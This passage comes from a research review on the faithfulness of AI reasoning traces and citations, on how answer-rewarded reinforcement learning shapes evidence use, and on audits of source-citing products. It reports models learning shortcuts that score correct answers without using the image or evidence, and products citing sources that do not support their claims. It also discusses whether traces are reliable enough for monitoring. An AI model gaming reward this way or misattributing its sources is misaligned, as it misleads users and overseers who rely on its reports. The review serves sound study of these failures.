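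Others accept that traces omit things but argue that they are still useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as a full account of the model's thinking. For monitoring, it may be enough that the trace contains the information needed to notice a problem. According to a comment on the forum post about *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down because doing so takes little reasoning, but it may have to write out a long chain of difficult steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

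*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) focuses more on how researchers use chains of thought. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. An explanation of a particular diagnosis has to meet a stricter standard than a monitor that only needs to catch some signs of trouble.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When a trace omits a hint that influenced the answer, this shows that traces don't reliably list every influence, but not that the model ignored the trace. For questions about documents, a trace is likely to be more informative when the model has to combine several unfamiliar facts than when it could answer immediately from memory.

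### Planting words to move a citation

Citations raise the same problem. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They therefore expect that if adding irrelevant text elsewhere doesn't change the answer, it won't change the citation either.

They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions using five passages and cited its sources. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, into another passage and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in:

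- 57% of cases if the passage was relevant but had not been cited
- 55% if the model had cited it for something else
- 12% if it was a random passage.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They chose the four words to plant in each case by a fixed rule based on word length, then checked the citation on the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original one. In the Heath Ledger case, the citation moved to the cartoon summary even though the planted words don't identify Ledger's role or the film.

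### The missing control

To find out how often the planted words caused a citation, the researchers also need to know how often the model would have cited the passage without them. Khan and Bhuyan therefore calculate

attributable rate = P(cited with planted words) − P(cited without them).

When the planted words were added to a passage already in the prompt, removing them restores the original prompt exactly. The model always output its most probable next token, so it should then repeat its original answer. If that answer did not cite the cartoon summary, the control rate is zero and no subtraction is needed.

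Comparing results with and without the planted words is especially important when the altered passage is one the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan found that the model cited such passages somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the question set. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. On Natural Questions, for example, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them. The high rate was therefore a result of how they selected the passages, not evidence of post-rationalisation, and editing the passages made the model cite them less often.

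When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the control rate for these passages was almost zero, and the planted words did have an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. The artefact therefore came from counting citations anywhere in the answer. Wallat and colleagues describe checking citations for the same statement, so their 55% figure doesn't necessarily have this fault.

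For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and their combined rate is about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and either difference might explain its lower rate.

These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. Part of the difference arises because they left out answers in which the phrase did not reappear. It reappeared in 63% to 70% of answers, so counting the others as unaffected would lower their rate to between about 36% and 40%. Differences in models, prompts and planted phrases may explain the remaining gap.

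### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan call a moved citation post-rationalised, but they acknowledge another explanation. The prompt restricts the model to the passages, and the planting puts some of the claim's words in the altered passage, so the model may be following the instruction clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

The result also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the name from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. In that case, the answer would have depended on the evidence even though the citation was unfaithful. A citation that stays in place can also be unfaithful, as the Berlin example showed. The attributable rate therefore measures how easily a few copied words can redirect a citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

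Changing the fact in the cited passage would be a more direct test. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the model responds to such a change, either by changing its answer or by turning to another passage or its memory. They did not test this condition.

### Search agents trained on right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether RLVR improves citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other researchers had trained from that model. All three agents were rewarded for right answers during training, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none was rewarded for citing the right source. All four models received the same five passages and could not search for more. The table shows the attributable rates for relevant passages that the model had not cited.

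| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was reliably better than the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, and not even there when the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer.

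The study could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points, which is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that set, the 95% interval for the change is −6.9 to +4.2 points, so the training could have nearly halved the rate or raised it by almost a third. The results rule out a very large improvement but not a moderate one.

The agents were also working in an unfamiliar way, since their developers had trained them to search over several turns. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two may have answered different kinds of questions. The study also had no version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

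Khan and Bhuyan propose using the test during training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. They always added those words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the last few words of each passage. Varying their position would make that shortcut harder to learn, but training would still not directly reward the model for citing the passage it had used.

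## Training models on answer correctness

When answer accuracy is the training target, a model learns whatever raises it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correct final answers and compares each response's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. A correct guess based on the question's wording gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the document. Some experiments found that this kind of training weakens the use of evidence, while others found that it improves reasoning.

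### Outcome and process feedback

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of two ways to train a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. With outcome feedback, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those with the right final answer. With process feedback, it learned from worked solutions that people had written.

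On new problems, the version trained with outcome feedback and the one trained with process feedback gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions after outcome feedback and 11.4% after process feedback. The raters often disagreed, but the rate was higher after outcome feedback whether an error counted only if both raters marked it (7.9% against 4.8%) or if either did (31.7% against 18.0%).

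These figures show that outcome feedback left more faulty steps than copying people did. They don't show that it made the reasoning worse, because nobody rated the model's steps before training. The fault in the published example is also minor. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but one of its steps was "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

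Uesato and colleagues also trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the answers only 77% of the time. When the researchers used its scores as the reward instead of checking answers directly, the share of right answers that contained a faulty step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The second model had therefore learned to recognise sound steps from labels for answers alone. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right number.

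### Two medical models with the same score

Questions about medical images often do have another route to the right answer. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images. One was the base model. The second had gone through RLVR on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the third through RLVR on questions with images from a set called PMC-VQA. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four medical sets, with the right image, with a plain grey one and with a wrong one from the same set. The main measures are:

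- **Visual reliance score:** accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the wrong one.
- **Blank drop:** accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the grey one.
- **Image sensitivity:** the share of questions on which the right and wrong images lead to different answers, whether or not either answer is correct.

On VQA-RAD, the radiology set, the two trained versions had the same accuracy.

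| VQA-RAD | Base model | RLVR on text | RLVR on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right image | 54% | 63% | 63% |
| Accuracy, grey image | 44% | 51% | 44% |
| Accuracy, wrong image | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Visual reliance score | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Image sensitivity | 43% | 42% | 29% |

The image-trained version relies on the image most by the first measure and least by the second. Zafar and colleagues suggest that a model can raise its visual reliance score by matching text patterns better. But the question's text is the same with either image, so text patterns alone can't make a model more accurate with the right image than with the other.

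Arithmetic gives a simpler explanation. Let b be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the right image, h the share it gets right only with the wrong image, and w the share on which it gives two different wrong answers. Then

visual reliance = b − h

image sensitivity = b + h + w.

On yes/no questions, w is zero. If all 100 questions were yes/no, b and h would be 28% and 14% for the text-trained version, and 23% and 6% for the image-trained one. The image-trained version changed its answer on 13 fewer questions. Most of this drop in sensitivity would then be an improvement, because on eight of those 13 questions the text-trained version would have been right only with the wrong image.

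Low sensitivity isn't always a fault. A perfect model would answer "Is the liver normal?" the same way for two healthy patients. Across the four sets, 60.2% of the image-trained version's answers stayed the same, but this doesn't prove Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that these answers ignored the image entirely.

Another measure, "hallucinated visual reasoning", counts responses that describe something in the image but whose answer stays the same when the model is given the wrong image. On VQA-RAD, the image-trained version's answer stayed the same for 69.6% of responses with such a description and 71% of all responses, so this measure adds little information beyond image sensitivity.

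A hundred questions per set is too few to support most of the detailed claims. If the two trained versions' results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap in sensitivity is roughly 0 to 26 points. Comparing the versions question by question might narrow that interval. The 0.03 gap in visual reliance is much too small to rank them. On PathVQA, a pathology set, the text-trained version scored 56% with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones, but the interval for its visual reliance score, −0.21 to 0.05, includes zero.

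Two results are firmer. Over all 400 questions, image sensitivity was 48.2% for the base model and 39.8% for the image-trained version, and it was lower for the image-trained version on every set. On PMC-VQA, the source of the training questions, accuracy with the wrong image rose from 25% for the base model to 44% for the image-trained version, while accuracy with the right image rose only from 50% to 57%. The image-trained version had evidently learned patterns that work without the right image.

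### The July follow-up

In July, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same models and question sets and found that neither trained version was significantly more accurate than the base model over the 400 questions. This weakens the March claim that RLVR improved accuracy while making the models use images less.

The July follow-up is not an independent replication, because its averages match the March figures almost to the last digit. But the test is described differently: a "shuffled" image was another image from the set in March, and the right image cut into patches and rearranged in July. These descriptions can hardly both be right for the same results. The July paper also reverses the meaning of image sensitivity, which now means the share of answers that stay the same.

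It does add a condition with no image. The base model scored 34.5% without an image and 56.5% with one, a gain of 22 points. The image-trained version scored 54.8% and 58.8%, a gain of 4 points. This is the strongest sign that training on correct answers taught a model to answer without the image. With a grey image, however, the base model and the image-trained version scored nearly the same, 43.5% and 46.3%. The base model's low score without an image may therefore come partly from how it responds when nothing is attached, for example by declining to answer.

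### When rewarding answers improves reasoning

There is evidence for the opposite effect in mathematics. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with their base models using Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. They reported that the RLVR models did better with one attempt but worse with many. They inferred that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

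Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that many of the base model's right answers come from bad reasoning. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. If d of G sampled responses pass both tests,

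CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − d, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Pass@K has the same formula, with d counting every right answer.

On the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR version when measured by Pass@K, but the RLVR version stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024 when measured by CoT-Pass@K. The difference was small on two easier sets, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

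Wen and colleagues used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to mark each reasoning trace several times, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The model may still give higher marks to reasoning in the style of models trained like it. The marks also measure whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it is faithful.

They also give a proof of why rewarding answers can help. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Relative to that average, the two kinds of response earn

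correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β).

With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, correct reasoning receives an average reward 0.49 above the overall average and flawed reasoning 0.21 below it, so training favours correct reasoning even though nobody checks the reasoning. This holds only when α is larger than β. If a shortcut is right as often as correct reasoning, both receive the same average reward, and if the shortcut is right more often, training favours the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions.

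After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those responses still had flawed reasoning. When every attempt in a group is correct, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing further from that group, even if some of the reasoning is flawed.

### Right answers after wrong traces

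Natural-language reasoning is hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then a path from start to goal. A program can check every step. They trained other models on "swapped" traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with a trace from a different maze. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the type it trained on.

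| Training mazes and traces | Solved, before → after | Valid traces among solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Loops possible, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Loops possible, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The swapped traces were useless as explanations, but the models trained on them solved more mazes. A model trained without traces on loop-free mazes solved only 10.0%, so writing some trace helps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

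In the third row, the share of valid traces fell sharply as training rewarded right answers. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%, so newly solved mazes with invalid traces don't fully explain the drop. In the first row, validity held steady. One possible reason for the difference is that a maze without loops has only one direct route, while a maze with loops may have several, which gives a faulty search more chances to end in an acceptable path. In Wen and colleagues' terms, β would be higher for mazes with loops. The validity test is strict, since a single illegal step fails even a very long trace.

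Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tried something similar with questions about supplied text. One question was where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace identifies the type of time relation and the relevant fact, which is that he was at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. After training on deliberately wrong traces paired with right answers, a small Llama model cited his time at an air force college in 1959, then correctly answered with the museum.

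On CoTemp QA, the source of that question, Qwen3-1.7B was 63.9% accurate after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after training on correct ones and 60.3% after training without traces. On Microsoft's MARCO questions, the same model was more accurate after training on correct traces (26.3%) than on wrong ones (20.3%). Correct traces led to higher accuracy in four of the seven combinations of model and question set, and wrong traces did in the other three.

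The wrong-trace models also picked the right fact surprisingly often (56.9% of the time for Qwen on CoTemp QA), which suggests that some of the "wrong" facts or the scoring were faulty. Even so, the Hasratyan example shows that a model can be trained to give a right answer after citing evidence that doesn't support it.

The two experiments show that accuracy doesn't require good traces. They don't show that RLVR normally produces bad ones, because the researchers put the bad traces into the training data.

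### What separates the cases

Rewarding correct answers tends to improve a model's reasoning when flawed reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. This is often true of hard mathematics, but less true of medical questions whose wording gives the answer away. When flawed reasoning can still produce correct answers, training can improve the answers while weakening their support, as when answer-only training on the GRACE questions lowered the smallest model's share of supported steps. RFEval's lower faithfulness scores after RLVR are weaker evidence of this effect, since they may only reflect better rejection of planted errors.

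The model must also use the evidence successfully now and then before training can reward it for doing so. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrated this in a text game. A key normally opens a chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, then after k failures with the key the probability of a changed lock is

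ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

When ν is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability exceeds about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice before switching.

Small models trained on such games hedged at first. Rewarding wins made them more decisive in the right direction, lowering the chance of switching from 22% to 10% after one failure and raising it from 56% to 77% after two. So although the key wins most games, the training didn't simply strengthen the habit of using it.

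But when the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions after two failures in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training instead reduced the small probability the model had given the switch by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. When that number was about 35, a run had even odds of learning the switch.

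The models in this experiment are tiny, and the evidence they receive is a key that fails rather than a document. Still, the experiment explains how the same reward can lead to opposite outcomes, because a model that rarely succeeds by following the evidence is rewarded for its old habit instead.

### Rewarding evidence use

The same problem arises when an answer depends on several passages in a long text. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, prove that if the reward depends only on the answer, the learning signal for choosing a needed passage is at most

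p(1 − p) × δ × q,

where p is the chance of choosing that passage, δ is the most it can add to the expected reward, and q is the chance that the attempt also includes the other passages that make it useful. If a question needs four passages and the model picks each independently 20% of the time, q is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The model then almost never gets credit for choosing any one of them.

Their remedy is to have the model list the passages it needs before answering, and to add a reward for the list:

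0.1F + 0.9aF.

F measures how well the list matches the annotated passages, with extra weight on finding all of them, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Most of the extra reward therefore also requires a right answer. On RULER-QA, a synthetic test with long texts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.2% before training, 73.2% after answer-only training and 88.9% after training with the extra reward. In a separate run with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the list improved performance quickly at first, but performance later declined.

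Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, reward the effect of each passage instead of its match with a list. The model can add a passage to its notes, link two passages or drop one. A separate, fixed model then calculates how much the notes help it predict the right answer. If L(∅) is its average error in predicting that answer without notes and L(E) its error with notes E, the value of the notes is roughly

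(L(∅) − L(E)) / L(∅).

The reward for adding a passage depends on how much the passage raises this value and how much the value would fall if the passage were removed at the end. The second part uses the removal test as a reward.

Both teams used LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents. In the table, the runs with 46,000 training questions are from Chen and colleagues, and those with 9,000 are from Gao and Marttinen.

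| Model | Training questions | Before training | Answer reward | Plus matching passages | Plus effect of passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46,000 | 30.4% | 32.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 46,000 | 40.2% | 39.8% | 46.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,000 | 29.9% | 32.0% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9,000 | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9,000 | 43.7% | 43.5% | 44.6% | 48.8% |

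Rewarding evidence raised accuracy in every case, while rewarding the answer alone had little effect on any of these models. It is less clear whether the more elaborate reward is better. With Llama, Chen and colleagues reached 36.2% accuracy by rewarding matching passages, almost as high as the 36.6% from the newer method, though they used about five times as many questions.

These gains are good evidence that the extra rewards help models answer, but they don't prove that the models use the passages they select. In MAVEN, the reward measures how much the passages help the separate model, which may differ from how much they help the model being trained.

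The July follow-up on medical images comes closer to rewarding use directly. Zafar and colleagues trained a new version of the base model, CORAL, with this reward:

1 if the answer is right + 0.5 if the answer changes when a similar image replaces the right one.

Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.75 to 12.5 points. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. The reward was meant to discourage the model from giving the same answer when the image was shuffled, but the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 51.8% for the base model to 69.8% after training.

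The choice of replacement images may be part of the reason. The researchers picked images whose recorded answers differed from the original's, but each recorded answer apparently belonged to the replacement image's own question, so the right answer to the original question could be the same for both images. Some pairs also had a similarity of 1.00 after rounding, so they may have been the same picture with two different questions. In such cases the reward would favour changing an answer that was still correct. A sounder method would ask the same question about both images and reward the model only when it answers correctly for both.

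## Audits of products that answer with sources

Users of a commercial product can ask it questions, check the answers and open the sources it cites, but they usually can't change the passages it retrieves or how its model is trained. Auditors run the same checks systematically, and three large audits have looked at both whether the answers were correct and whether the cited sources supported them.

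In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the US market. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists at 22 broadcasters rate AI assistants' answers about the news. The AI startup Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, for *The New York Times*. The Star also published the Times article, under the title *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026).

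| | Legal tools | News assistants | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | AI Overviews based on Gemini 2, then on Gemini 3 |
| Dates | March to May 2024 | May and June 2025 | October 2025 and February 2026 |
| Sample | 202 questions per tool | 2,709 answers to 30 questions in 14 languages | 4,326 searches each time |
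| Judges | The researchers, by hand | Journalists | GPT-5 for correctness, Oumi's own model for support |
| Test of correctness | Relevant, with no false statement | Facts and quotations are accurate | Matches the SimpleQA reference answer |
| Test of support | Key legal claims cite sources that apply and support them | The cited sources support the claims | The cited text supports every claim |

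### Similar accuracy, different support

The four news assistants were about equally accurate but differed widely in sourcing, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of each assistant's answers, and significant sourcing problems in 15% of answers from Copilot and Perplexity, 24% from ChatGPT and 72% from Gemini. At least half of Gemini's answers must therefore have had a significant sourcing problem without a significant accuracy problem.

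Gemini's 72% covers other faults besides citations that don't support a claim. It gave no link to specific content in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above five links to other organisations. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the prompts may have encouraged this by asking each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

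When Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 in AI Overviews, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Correctness concerned only the question asked, while support covered everything in the overview. An overview could give the right date, cite a page that stated it, and still fail on support because of an unsupported detail about something else. The 56% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the correct answers lacked a source for the answer itself. With Gemini 3, the cited text supported 67% of individual claims. If each claim independently had that chance of being supported, an overview with two claims would be fully supported 45% of the time and one with four claims 20%. So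 if Gemini 3 writes longer overviews than Gemini 2, length alone could explain part of the change.

Oumi also compared the overviews only with the passages they linked to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page would have counted as unsupported. Oumi had a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building models like the one that judged support. Its staff checked that model's judgments by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found few errors.

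A Google spokesperson replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it. That largely answers the objection about mistakes, but not the one about whether the questions are typical. Neither objection explains why support got worse while accuracy improved on the same set of questions.

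### Single answers that come apart from their sources

In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. It then correctly stated that Francis was elected in March 2013 and was the first Latin American and the first Jesuit to become pope, but it cited Wikipedia's article about Yle, which doesn't contain that information. Checking only whether this second statement was true would not have revealed the citation error.

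A product can also give a wrong answer while citing a source that contradicts it. When someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its inductees. Ask Practical Law AI told the researchers that the US government can be sued over certain wrongs committed by federal officers only if the officer was acting to search, seize evidence or make an arrest. According to the article it cited, the officer need not have been doing any of these things.

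A claim can also match its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he came first among technology journalists. A day later, Google also ranked him first and mentioned his victory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

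### What the legal hallucination rates combine

Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support a claim. An "accurate" response must be correct and properly sourced. An "incomplete" one declines to answer or gives no citation for a key claim.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
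| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses much more often. When incomplete responses are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's responses and 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's contained hallucinations. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers are at a disadvantage because one false statement is enough to fail a response.

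The researchers judged support only for correct responses, so their scores don't separate wrong answers caused by misreading a good source from those caused by relying on a bad one. To find likely causes, they compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool listed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively, and a response could have several causes. The figures suggest that Lexis+ AI needed better retrieval and Westlaw better reasoning, but the tools don't show which parts of a document reached the model.

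Their test of support is also stricter than asking whether a source states the claim. The source must be good law in the right place and time, so an accurate summary of an overruled case fails. This suits lawyers, but it means the rates aren't comparable with those for news or web search. The scoring was fairly consistent. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, put 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses in the same category as the first marker (kappa 0.77).

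LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. After the tests, it released a new version and said it promised such citations, not perfection. The researchers point out that the citations are hallucination-free only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, which may contradict the answer. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted access after the first results came out.

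### Medical references and research agents

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, splits citation checking into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. It cites SourceCheckup, a study of medical answers, as finding that working links did not ensure full support from the sources, even when the model had retrieved documents.

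The gap between the first two questions matters for deep-research agents, which search at length and write reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on 130 research questions. Its strictest check identifies sources that exist and are on topic but don't support the facts attributed to them.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two other tests. In one, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. In the other, DRACO, which used 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tasks and scoring were different, so the lower scores don't show that agents have got worse.

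### Correctness and support in a test workspace

A team that builds its own system can record exactly what evidence the model received. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, did this with an invented company workspace of three documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages. They asked two models 100 questions, first with only the documents available and then with all three kinds of record. They scored whether each answer contained the expected facts and, separately, whether the available evidence supported it, which they call faithfulness.

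| | Correctness | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, documents only | 53.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, all records | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2, documents only | 45.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2, all records | 47.0% | 75.0% |

These averages include partial credit. For Gemini with documents only, at least 31 of the 100 answers must have scored higher for support than for correctness. One question needed two dates, one from the release plan and one from the task list. With documents alone, Gemini gave only the first date, which the release plan supported, and got half the marks for correctness. A response stating that the model lacks the evidence can also score full marks for support and none for correctness, if the answer was in records the model couldn't access.

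Some of the gap comes from out-of-date questions. Twenty of the 100 were left over from an earlier version of the workspace, and half of these ask about things that are no longer in it. Given all the records, Gemini scored 27.5% for correctness on those 20 questions and 86.25% on the other 80. The old questions account for 14.5 of the 25.5 points it lost, although it could often have answered them correctly by saying that the information was missing.

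The support score is only a proxy, because a program looks for expected and forbidden values in the answer and the evidence instead of checking every statement. An invented detail that isn't on its list could pass. The workspace is also tiny, and the researchers ran each question only once in each set-up. Like the accounting cases in FinRCA-Bench, the test shows what a team can measure when it controls the records, but its rates are weak evidence about real companies.

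### What auditors can see from outside

An audit tests the whole product, including parts that a benchmark of the underlying model would miss. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, it omits the citations that a lawyer most needs to check. Testing only GPT-4, which the tool appears to run on, would not reveal this problem.

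Audits can also use questions that people actually ask. The EBU and BBC took theirs from audience searches, such as "Why does Zelensky not wear suits?". The legal researchers deliberately wrote or chose difficult questions, and they say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The audit of AI Overviews used benchmark questions, which aren't realistic searches.

Auditors mainly lack the text that the model received. In the Yo-Yo Ma case, Google may have given the model only part of the page, or the model may have missed his name. The published answer looks the same whether the fault was in selecting the text or in reading it. Auditors also usually can't remove or alter a passage inside the product, so they can check whether a cited source supports a claim but not whether the model relied on that source.

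Comparisons between products are rarely controlled. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no documents. This suggests that retrieval helps, but the tools may also have had different instructions and extra checks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

The products' answers also change over time. Lexis+ AI's answers shifted while the researchers were still testing it, and Google can give right and wrong answers to the same search seconds apart. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in December 2024 and 37% about six months later, but three of the four assistants were tested in paid or business versions in the first round and free versions in the second. For Gemini, accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% of answers, while sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. The second round had only 237 answers across all four assistants, so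 the figures for any one of them are imprecise.

Repeating an audit often enough to follow these changes takes a lot of work. Some of the journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and the legal researchers had to paste in every question by hand because LexisNexis's terms forbid automated access. Oumi avoided most of that work by using models as judges, but its results depend on how well those models judge whether a source supports an answer.
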